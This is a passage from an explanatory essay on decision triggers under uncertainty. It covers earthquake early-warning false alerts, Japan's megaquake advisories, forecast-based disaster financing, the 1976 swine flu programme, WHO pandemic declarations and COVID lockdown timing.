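ShakeAlert has a more independent source of data in about 950 satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved and send their data largely over separate links. But the software uses their magnitude estimate only when the seismometers indicate at least magnitude 6 and the positioning data at least 7, because that estimate is meant for tracking very large earthquakes. At magnitude 5.9, the stations could neither confirm the earthquake nor rule it out.

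Waiting for more seismometers to detect shaking would make false alerts less likely but would delay real ones. The chief scientist said that stations are about 20 km apart. P waves take about three seconds to cover that distance, and in that time the S waves reach places another 10 km out, which would then get no warning. USGS said in January that it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

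Operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations. This prevents another false alert from the same source but leaves the system with less data on real earthquakes there. On 13 April 2026, ShakeAlert issued a correct alert for a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Lyon County, where it had placed the false one, as ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026) reports. Three weeks earlier, USGS's automatic detection had listed several non-existent earthquakes in California. Their magnitudes were between 3.2 and 3.8, too small to set off phones, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026).

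The Nevada laboratory and USGS are planning to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026). Palma reports that this would require more stations and federal money. More stations would help prevent errors like those in December only if they did not all depend on the same link.

### Japan's week-long advisories

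Japan also issues week-long advisories based on the chance that a larger earthquake will follow an initial one. The main concern is the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, where great earthquakes have struck roughly every 100 to 150 years, most recently in 1944 and 1946.

On 8 August 2024 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near the trough's western end. The JMA consulted its expert panel and that evening issued its first "megaquake advisory". The agency put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more within a week at one in several hundred, several times the usual level. The estimate came from worldwide records, in which 6 of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, or about 0.4%, were followed by one that large within seven days. This is a leading-indicator trigger with a stated probability.

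The government asked people along the coast to carry on with daily life while they checked their emergency supplies, secured their furniture and made sure they knew their evacuation route. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution against a 0.4% risk is worthwhile if it costs less than 1/250 of the loss it avoids, and checking emergency supplies easily meets that condition. The government did not ask people to evacuate, a step Japan reserves for a higher level of warning that follows an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on part of the trough. The chance of another is then roughly one in fifteen, and people who could not escape a tsunami in time would have to leave for a week.

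Many people took precautions the government had not asked for, as in the shadow evacuation before Hurricane Rita, and these accounted for much of the advisory's cost. The advisory came just before the Obon holiday, one of the busiest travel periods of the year. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches, travellers cancelled hotel bookings, and the prime minister called off a trip to Central Asia. An economist at the Nomura Research Institute estimated the lost travel spending at nearly 200 billion yen, or about $1.3 billion.

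On 15 August, after a week without unusual activity along the trough, the government ended its call for special caution and reminded people that a great earthquake could still come at any time. The advisory counts as a false alarm, but if the JMA's estimate is right, about 239 of every 240 such advisories would be false alarms, and one quiet week is almost no evidence against that estimate. Saying nothing or reassuring people also has risks. Italian experts stood trial over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, as a later section describes.

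In January 2025 the JMA's panel met again after another earthquake in the same area, but its magnitude of 6.7 was below the threshold of 7, so the agency issued no advisory. In December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off northern Japan led to the first advisory under a similar scheme for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku. The stated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake was about 1%, and none occurred that week either.

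## Disaster aid released by a forecast

An aid agency that receives a drought forecast usually has to find money before it can act. Forecasters gave 11 months of warning before famine struck southern Somalia in 2011, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. As Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recount, donors covered only 47% of the aid agencies' joint appeal during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of famine being declared, donors had given more than the original appeal. By then conditions had worsened so much that the agencies nearly doubled their request.

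Later evaluations gave several reasons for the delay. Agencies and donors argued at length over strategy, and donors were uneasy about paying for a disaster that was likely but not certain. Acting when no disaster followed would have had serious consequences, while nobody was accountable for failing to act on a warning. A more certain forecast would have reassured the donors but would not have determined who had to act.

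In **forecast-based financing**, an aid agency and its donors agree in advance which forecast will release money, how much, what the money will pay for and who must carry out the work. Of the practices covered here, it is closest to an AI developer's if-then commitment, which also fixes the condition and the response in advance. The main difference is that the aid agency's condition is a prediction.

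### When a forecast is worth paying for

In 2015, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed a method that starts with a list of actions an agency could finish before a disaster. For each action, the agency checks how often a disaster has followed forecasts at or above a given probability, and whether the losses avoided would exceed the costs.

The basic cost-loss rule charges the same for a false alarm as for a hit. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add the extra cost of acting in vain, here called *D*, such as lost reputation or the return of supplies to the warehouse. If *C* is the cost of acting, *L* the loss avoided, *a* the number of hits and *b* the number of false alarms, then acting on every alarm is better than never acting when

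*L* × *a* > *C* × (*a* + *b*) + *D* × *b*.

Dividing by the number of alarms and rearranging gives

correct alarm ratio > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*).

Suppose *C* is 1 and *L* is 10. If acting on a false alarm costs nothing extra, the action is worthwhile when more than 10% of alarms are correct. If it costs an extra 2, more than 25% must be correct.

In the English and Welsh pilot scheme, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, which is also 25%. At these costs, acting on every advisory would cost 36, plus 54 for the 27 false alarms. The total of 90 equals the losses avoided in the nine floods, so the responders would break even. With the same *C* and *L*, the 70% threshold they wanted implies an extra cost of 20 for each false alarm, twice the loss from a flood. A manager who expects to lose her job over a false alarm might set the cost that high, but the residents she protects probably would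 not. In a survey, 86% of the responders called the alerts useful, but only 59% said they had done anything in response to an advisory.

The public can also lose a lot when a forecast is wrong. In 1998 forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to bring drought to southern Africa. Farmers planted less, but the drought did not come, and the public backlash showed that many people had mistaken a raised probability of drought for a firm prediction. An agency that recommends planting less therefore needs a much better forecast than one that hands out water purification tablets, which people can keep for the next flood.

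The inequality averages over all the alarms above a threshold, so it can hide forecasts that aren't worth acting on. Suppose an agency acts on 100 forecasts with a 40% chance of disaster and 100 with a 5% chance. Its correct alarm ratio is 22.5%, above the 10% bar, yet acting on the weaker forecasts costs 100 units and avoids losses of only 50. The agency should therefore check each range of probabilities separately. The British scheme made that possible by issuing alerts at three levels, for a 10%, 20% and 40% chance of extreme rain.

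*D* is also hard to estimate, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues acknowledge that it may change with experience. An agency that has just acted in vain may be reluctant to risk doing so again, while a missed disaster can weaken confidence in the whole system. An agency also cannot put a price on every loss, so its managers still have to judge whether the result is acceptable.

The Red Cross planned to try the method in Uganda and Togo, with €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo from the German Red Cross. An agency with a fixed budget divides it among the forecast levels in proportion to the chance of disaster at each, then drops any level whose share is too small to pay for a useful action. The Togo pilot could build on an existing system in which volunteers upstream watch colour-coded river gauges and alert villages downstream when the water reaches red.

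### Early action protocols

In 2018 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) began paying for such plans from its emergency fund. IFRC's *DREF Guidelines 2020* describes the arrangement as an "automatic allocation" of money for early action. To qualify, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society must write an **early action protocol**, a formal plan that sets out the trigger, the actions, the budget and who does what.

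The society first studies past disasters to learn what level of flooding, for example, did serious harm and whether the available forecasts can predict it, and then sets the trigger. According to PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols*, protocols are meant for extreme events that happen about once every five years. A validation committee reviews the plan before the IFRC approves it.

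An approved protocol lasts five years and can draw up to 500,000 Swiss francs, according to Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Action by the DREF*. Part of the money pays for supplies that the society stores near the area at risk, and part for training and other yearly preparation. The society receives the rest only when the forecast reaches the trigger, to pay for the early actions.

Good protocols start with cheap actions. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues advise against evacuating people on a low probability but see little harm in a flood drill that turns out to be unnecessary. An agency can also divide its trigger into two stages, so that an early forecast starts cheap preparations and a later one releases the main funds. If the later forecast does not confirm the danger, the agency stops before spending much.

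Writing the rule in advance also protects staff. Without one, an employee who spends money on a flood that never comes has made a personal decision that looks wrong afterwards, so many employees refuse to act unless they are certain. Under a protocol, managers and donors have already accepted that some alarms will be false. The employee only has to show that the forecast reached the threshold and that she followed the plan. If she does nothing, she has to explain why. However, the people who receive the warning did not agree to the protocol and may still lose trust in the agency after a false alarm.

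### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The most detailed evaluation of such a scheme concerns the July 2020 floods along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which were among the worst in decades. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had agreed a two-stage trigger for aid funded by the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). The first stage required a chance of more than 50% that the river's flow would exceed a one-in-five-year level for three days running. The second required a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

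The forecast reached the first stage on 4 July, and WFP started telephoning poor households on existing aid lists to check their details. It reached the second stage on 11 July, and from 14 July WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each (about $53, or two weeks' food) through their mobile accounts. More than half received the money on the first day, though one batch did not go out until 30 July. On average, the money arrived seven days before the water peaked locally. After the 2019 floods, cash from the same UN fund had taken 100 days to arrive.

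Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared 6,803 households selected for the payment with 2,235 from the same lists that WFP had excluded. WFP could pay only through the company bKash, so households without a working account there received nothing. Interviewers telephoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the payment, and surveyed a smaller sample after five months. The table's figures for households with the payment are the average for households without it plus the payment's estimated effect.

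| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Households that received the cash also lost slightly less livestock, crops and property. After five months the other households had caught up in children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in the paid households were eating better.

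The largest effect in the 2026 paper, a 62% reduction in going without food, is among the least certain. It comes from the smaller survey, in which 1,441 households recalled what had happened five months earlier. A previous WFP summary put the reduction at 36%.

The study was not a randomised trial, so households with working bKash accounts may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the results. They had slightly more schooling, and Pople and colleagues had no data on income or wealth from before the flood. However, the welfare results were similar among households whose respondent had no schooling, and among households paid on 14 July, who had no time to reactivate an old account in the hope of getting money. Some of the benefit may have come from the payment acting as a warning, since only 60% of the unpaid households said they had received any warning of the flood.

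The evaluation compares cash with no cash, so it cannot show whether cash before a flood is better than the same amount a few days after. If a quick payment afterwards worked as well, WFP could pay once a flood was observed and avoid false alarms. The preparations in the table are a reason to pay beforehand, since people can only move livestock to safety before the flood arrives, but the differences are only a few percentage points. Pople and colleagues also examined whether each extra day of lead time helped. The apparent gains for children's meals and life satisfaction were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. There is much stronger evidence that paying seven days before the peak is better than paying 100 days after it.

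The study also doesn't cover a false alarm, because the flood came. Pople and colleagues point out that if the flood never comes, the payment still benefits poor families. In the inequality, this makes *D* negative. If a household gets half as much value from the money as it cost, *D* is −0.5, and with *C* = 1 and *L* = 10 the probability needed to justify acting falls from 10% to about 5%. Cash is therefore one of the easiest measures to justify on a doubtful forecast. The Jamuna forecasts, however, were reliable, because Bangladesh has favourable geography and has invested in river forecasting for decades. The same scheme would do less good in a country with poorer forecasts.

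### Activations and false alarms

Aid agencies have since expanded the approach. The figures for 2025 come from the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), and those for earlier years from the Anticipation Hub and PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*.

| | Activations | Money released ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | 54 |
| 2023 | 98 | 198 |
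| 2024 | 121 | 111 |
| 2025 | 146 | almost 120 |

The number of plans in force rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025, but the average amount released per activation fell from $2 million in 2023 to about $0.8 million in 2025. According to the Anticipation Hub, the activations of 2025 reached 9.6 million people, and early warnings covered many more. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* puts the approach at less than 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2023.

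A forecast can activate an aid protocol without a disaster following. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) reports how often each happened under a simplified kind of protocol, introduced in 2022 with smaller budgets and looser requirements for forecasts. By June 2025 the IFRC had approved 21 of these protocols, and five had been activated. The expected hazard occurred in three cases: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece. The floods expected in Nepal and Djibouti did not occur.

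That is a correct alarm ratio of 60%, well above the minimum in most of the examples here, although five cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. Timing was the bigger problem. In two of the three correct alarms, activation came much closer to the event than planned, so only one of the five gave the intended lead time before a real hazard. The review did not assess whether the early actions helped people.

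The money can also be late. In Djibouti the forecast reached the trigger on 14 November 2023, and the Red Crescent notified the IFRC the next day. The IFRC's money took seven more days to arrive. The Red Crescent had started work on 16 November with its own funds and finished on the 23rd, so a society without reserves would have missed almost all of that period. The UN fund can move much faster. It took 13 minutes to release money before Cyclone Jude reached Mozambique in early 2025, according to ReliefWeb.

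In Somalia in 2024, WFP and the government activated a flood plan and paid some people up to eight days before the water arrived, as allAfrica's *COP30* reports. This is a clear improvement on 2011, but acting on a flood a week away is easier than acting on a drought that develops over many months. Donors have far more time to argue about a drought, and an agency has to decide at what point in a gradual decline to release the money.

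### Disasters that the trigger misses

The quality of a protocol is limited by the records used to set its trigger. Twenty years of data contain about four floods of the kind that happens once in five years. If a proposed trigger would have caught three of them, its estimated hit rate is 75%. But a trigger that catches only half of such floods in the long run would still catch at least three out of four nearly a third of the time. Many African countries also lack working weather stations, which makes both the forecasts and the records of past disasters less reliable. Satellite data can fill some of the gaps.

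A high trigger reserves money for the worst disasters and reduces false alarms, but it may not be met for years. A one-in-five-year event has about a 33% chance of not occurring during a five-year protocol, and a 64% chance of not occurring during a two-year protocol, the current limit for simplified protocols. If the event doesn't occur, the society maintains its stocks and trains its volunteers without finding out whether the plan works. The IFRC's review recommends extending simplified protocols to five years.

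High triggers also exclude disasters that fall just short of them. In Bangladesh, a forecast five centimetres below the trigger would have released no cash, even though the river would have been 80 centimetres above the government's danger level. Lower triggers for cheaper actions would make this cut-off less abrupt. WFP's telephone calls cost little compared with the payments, so under the inequality they could have started when the chance of severe flooding was well below 50%. Starting earlier might also have reduced the number of households paid late.

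When severe floods hit Pakistan in September 2025, the Red Crescent had a simplified protocol for the Kabul River, but the river forecasts never reached its trigger. Much of the damage in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas the protocol covered. A fuller protocol was still awaiting the IFRC's final signature at the end of August, when conditions on the Chenab and Indus rivers reached its triggers. The IFRC could not pay under an unapproved protocol, so the work depended on German money.

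In March 2025 the IFRC approved a Colombian Red Cross protocol for helping people who flee armed conflict. Its triggers include official documents, such as the minutes of local committees that deal with victims of the conflict. Armed groups sometimes cause officials to delay or suppress these documents, so the people responsible for the harm can also keep the trigger from being met. A late or missing document would prevent the Red Cross from delivering aid within the 72 hours the plan calls for.

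The IFRC's review recommends clearer guidance on whether a society may activate its plan when the formal trigger has not fired, and on who may decide. Allowing this would let staff act when the model misses a flood or someone suppresses a document. It would also weaken the protection that a fixed rule gives them, because a manager who may override the trigger can again be blamed for spending money in vain or pressed to wait by donors who doubt the danger.

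## Influenza in 1976 and 2009

The Red Cross agrees on its protocols before anyone knows which flood they will apply to. In 1976 the US government had no such plan when a new influenza virus appeared, and it had about two weeks to decide whether to order vaccine for the whole country. It chose to vaccinate everyone. No pandemic came, and the government stopped vaccinating after two and a half months because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare paralysis. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a rule ready when a pandemic came, but the pandemic was much milder than many governments had prepared for.

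### Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One recruit, who had refused to go to hospital, died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine influenza in four patients, including the dead man. Virologists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Since then it had circulated almost entirely in pigs, so few people under 50 had antibodies against it.

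*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next secretary of health, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, though *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official of the time, puts the number at about 200. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 19,000 people on the base, about a third of them recruits. The virus had clearly passed from person to person, but only 13 men were known to have fallen ill, and by March nobody had found human transmission anywhere else in the world.

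The case for alarm therefore depended on theory. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever the virus's surface proteins change substantially, as they had in 1957 and 1968. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent virologist, also argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics come every 11 years. But Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals ranging from 10 to 49 years.

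### Probabilities that nobody stated

On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met to discuss the outbreak. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. None gave a figure at the meeting, because they regarded such numbers as personal judgement rather than science. They also did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody at the meeting equated the two viruses.

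As the assessment moved up through the government, the doubts disappeared.

| 1976 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 10 March, committee members in private | Mostly 2–20% |
| 13 March, memo by CDC director David Sencer | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March, health secretary David Mathews to the budget director | An epidemic will come, with a projected one million American deaths |
| 22 March, advisers to President Ford | Possible, probability unknown |

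Without a probability, officials could not apply the cost-loss rule. Mathews reasoned that an unknown probability must be greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify action. Reuel Stallones, a committee member, described the committee's logic with a table of four outcomes, much like the table of hits and false alarms. The only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. The table therefore gave a false alarm no cost, which makes both *C* and *C*/*L* zero, so any chance of a pandemic justifies acting.

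A vaccination programme had costs, but it might still have passed the test. The pandemic of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. If mass vaccination could prevent half that many deaths, or 30,000, then at a 2% chance of a pandemic it would save 600 lives on average. The programme's budget was $135 million, so each life saved would cost $225,000 in 1976 dollars. At a 20% chance, the cost would be $22,500. Many governments would accept either figure, so the committee's private doubts did not make vaccination foolish.

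### One decision instead of two

Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs, and to have it ready by the next winter they needed to order more eggs within about two weeks. Officials could decide later whether to inject it, but Sencer's memo presented manufacture, planning and the vaccination of 213 million people as a single choice, "go or no go". White House officials knew that the press would probably get the memo if they refused, and one of them called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford announced the programme, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

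Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, had asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. A White House aide later raised the idea of starting production and deciding the rest later, but health officials told him that air travel would spread the virus too fast. The deputy budget director saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

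Splitting the decision would have saved little money, because vaccine accounted for $100 million of Sencer's $134 million estimate. But it would have given officials time to learn more about the virus and the vaccine before vaccinating healthy people.

### From field trials to suspension

Officials had assumed that one dose would protect anyone. In June, trials showed that children would need two doses, and there was not enough vaccine. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the officials and advisers understood that most children would go unvaccinated unless the disease reappeared, but they did not tell the public.

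Then insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine. In 1974 a federal court had upheld a $200,000 award against a vaccine maker for failing to warn of a risk. Insurers feared that 200 million vaccinations would bring an incalculable number of claims, and that even baseless ones would be expensive to fight. Without insurance, the manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine.

Congress had little sympathy until early August, when an unknown respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days, until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. The scare had still created enough support for the legislation to pass a week later. The law required people to bring claims against the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

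Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so in a programme of this size some would die within a day of vaccination by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told the states and the press this beforehand.

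In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and a quick survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. Officials could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured, so they suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. Only one new case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had turned up that autumn.

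In January 1977 the CDC estimated that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times more likely. About one vaccinated person in 105,000 developed it, and one in two million died. Among 40 million vaccinated people, that implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

At the end of January another strain of influenza, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released this combined vaccine for elderly and chronically ill people. The risk of the side effect was the same as before, but it now looked acceptable because these people faced a disease that was actually spreading.

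### Whether a review would have stopped it

Congress's auditors recommended that officials who must decide on very limited data should set points at which to re-evaluate the programme. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered it three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that these reviews took place, but object that nobody in March had written down the assumptions behind the programme or what evidence would change the plan, so the reviewers in June and July had nothing to check the new evidence against.

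The record largely supports them. In June, Sabin, who had backed the programme in March, proposed storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Most of the advisers voted to continue, partly because state officials said their plans had gone too far to change. In July, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper said no. A pandemic was still possible, he said, and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping each week, but officials had described the probability only as unknown, so they had no estimate to lower.

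If they had used numbers, it could have. Suppose an expert started at 10% and thought that, if a pandemic was on its way, there was an 80% chance of another outbreak somewhere by September, after the southern hemisphere's winter. If none appeared, her estimate should fall to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

By the same calculation, the committee's range of 2–20% would have fallen to about 0.4–5%.

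That might still not have stopped the programme. At one death in two million, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. If vaccination saved 30,000 lives in a pandemic, it would on average save more people than it killed as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 0.33%. This threshold applies if the alternative is doing nothing. If the government could instead store the vaccine, use it once an outbreak began and still save half of the 30,000, vaccinating early would save only the other half, and the threshold would double to 0.67%. If the stored vaccine could save nine-tenths, the threshold would be 3.3%, above most of the revised range. A review in September would therefore have had to consider how fast the country could vaccinate people once an outbreak began, and to guess the risk of side effects, which nobody had measured yet.

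### Storing the vaccine

The CDC argued that waiting would be too slow, because most vaccination programmes would take two or three months and immunity another two weeks, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two months. Sabin wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have finished within two months if swine flu had returned. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the CDC's staff study assumed a six-day working week and emergency workers with no previous training.

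Nobody tested these claims, but the pace of the programme gives some support to the CDC. In one of the busiest weeks, in November, 6.4 million people received the vaccine. At that rate, it would have taken 23 weeks to use the 146 million doses due by mid-January, though a real outbreak would surely have brought more staff and more willing patients. The slow pace also weakens the case for vaccinating in advance, because a programme running from October to March would have left many people unprotected for most of the winter.

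In an April letter to Sencer, Alexander had proposed, as a compromise, making the vaccine but hesitating to use it if no significant outbreak had occurred by September. He noted that in 1918 the first severe wave came after a longer period of warning, and argued that even a late start could reduce later waves. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a similar plan, in which a second outbreak of a stated size would automatically start mass vaccination. The Fort Dix cases would then be a leading-indicator trigger for making the vaccine, and the second outbreak would be an observed trigger for giving it.

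In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne defends his insistence on immediate vaccination as based on the science available in an unprecedented situation. That is a fair defence of ordering the vaccine, and Neustadt and Fineberg agree that the government had to respond in some way. It is a weaker defence of deciding in March to inject everyone, because securing eggs to produce the vaccine did not require that decision. Britain, with the same evidence, planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canada's health ministry recommended the vaccine for about half the population. But both countries had less access to vaccine than the United States, so their caution was not purely a judgement about the risk.

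The belief that influenza pandemics come in regular cycles survived the 1976 episode. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) quote a 2005 *New York Times* article suggesting that a pandemic might be due after 37 years without one.

### The pandemic phases of 2009

Before 1976 the United States mostly planned for a pandemic only once a new virus had appeared, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. By 2009 many governments had plans tied to WHO's six-phase pandemic scale. Phase 6, the highest, meant that a new virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. This was an observed trigger, and it measured only how far the virus had spread. A new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said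 at the time that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

Several European governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccine if WHO declared phase 6. Factories could not supply every country at once, so a contract secured a place in the queue. But phase 6 depended on how widely a virus had spread, so the governments had committed to buying vaccine regardless of how much harm the virus did. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Part of the surplus arose because France had planned for two doses per person and one turned out to be enough for most people, the opposite of the mistake made in 1976.

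As the vaccine went unused, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Inside Story reports that two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, argued that WHO had stuck too rigidly to its existing plans. They also said that, shortly before the 2009 virus appeared, WHO had stopped requiring in its definition of a pandemic that the virus be completely novel and cause widespread, severe disease. They said the 2009 virus met only the new definition. Even before 2009, WHO's formal phases had not required severe disease. However, until May of that year a page on its website described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, so the public had reason to think the meaning of "pandemic" had changed.

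Some critics suspected commercial influence, though Schabas and Rau did not blame a conspiracy by drug companies. In 2010 an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. WHO had also kept secret who sat on the emergency committee that advised Chan, so outsiders could not check the members' interests.

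A review committee of outside experts, convened by WHO, reported in 2011. Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the 1976 study, chaired it. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy about the emergency committee, the needlessly complicated phases and the lack of a consistent way to measure severity. These criticisms are more convincing than the finding on commercial interests, which sceptics had some reason to discount because WHO had chosen the reviewers, since they were unwelcome to WHO.

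A measure of severity would have been hard to apply in the first weeks of an outbreak, because doctors find the sickest patients first. At Fort Dix, one death among 13 known patients suggests a fatality rate of 8%, but if 500 recruits caught the virus, the rate was 0.2%. A government that waits for a reliable figure may lose its place in the queue for vaccine. Contracts could let governments reserve factory capacity when a virus spreads and decide how much vaccine to order when the severity of the virus is clearer.

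In 2013 WHO separated its global phases from national action. The phases now describe the worldwide situation, and each government is supposed to assess its own risk and decide what to do. A WHO declaration therefore no longer implies that every country should do the same thing. The change also gives more work to health ministries with few experts of their own, and these ministries may follow WHO's phase anyway.

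### The new pandemic emergency

WHO can also raise an alarm under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 member states that has long allowed the director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The United States began the process of amending the regulations after COVID-19, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. Governments adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

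The director-general declares one after hearing an emergency committee of experts. The event must already qualify as an international emergency, the cause must be a communicable disease, and four conditions must all hold:

- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
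- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action.

The director-general can therefore treat each of the first three conditions as an observed trigger or a forecast trigger, and can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill. The second condition is also a rough test of severity, which phase 6 lacked. The 2009 virus would clearly have met the condition on spread, but much less clearly the one on health systems.

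The regulations do not specify what probability counts as a "high risk". One committee member might mean 10% and another 60%, and they could agree that the risk is high without discovering how much their estimates differ, as the American advisers did in 1976. If the committee recorded each member's estimate, it could see such disagreements and check later whether new evidence had changed the estimates.

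The declaration encourages countries to take protective measures, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), but WHO cannot compel them. Governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments or enter reservations. The United States and a few other countries rejected them. The South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries that considers the rejections misguided, says these countries acted mainly to assert their sovereignty over health security. A government that accepted the amendments can still make a vaccine contract depend on the new declaration, as several did with phase 6.

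## COVID-19 alert levels and lockdown decisions

In March 2020 COVID-19 was already spreading and killing people across Europe, and governments had to decide when to close schools and shops and tell people to stay at home. A lockdown costs far more than a stock of vaccine, so they had good reason not to act before they were sure a lockdown was necessary. But the clearest proof, overflowing hospitals, comes too late to be useful. Austin, Texas, therefore announced in advance how many hospital admissions would lead it to tighten restrictions. England had no such rule, and its ministers argued over each decision.

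### The cost of waiting

Suppose infections double every 4 days, patients reach hospital 12 days after infection, and a constant share of infected people needs a bed. A hospital admits 10 patients today. They caught the virus 12 days ago, and daily infections have doubled three times since then, so eight times as many people are catching it now. Even if a lockdown stops this growth today, admissions will climb to about 80 a day over the next 12 days. They will then level off or fall, depending on whether the lockdown holds daily infections steady or reduces them.

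A hospital that can cope with 80 admissions a day therefore needs the lockdown to start when it is admitting 10. If the authorities wait four more days, until it is admitting 20, admissions will peak at 160 a day.

England's first wave grew slightly faster than this. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) found that confirmed cases initially rose by about 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days. Under lockdown they fell by only about 4% a day. At those rates, undoing one week of growth takes about 33 days of lockdown. That is why Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting a week earlier could have cut England's full lockdown from 69 days to 35, and why a government that delays a lockdown to spare the economy may end up with a longer one.

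### How Austin chose its trigger

Austin's first stay-at-home order, on 24 March 2020, relied on a forecast. The model in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand* projected that a two-week delay would leave the city short of intensive-care beds. Texas made Austin start reopening on 1 May, and the mayor and the county's chief official asked the modellers when to close the city again.

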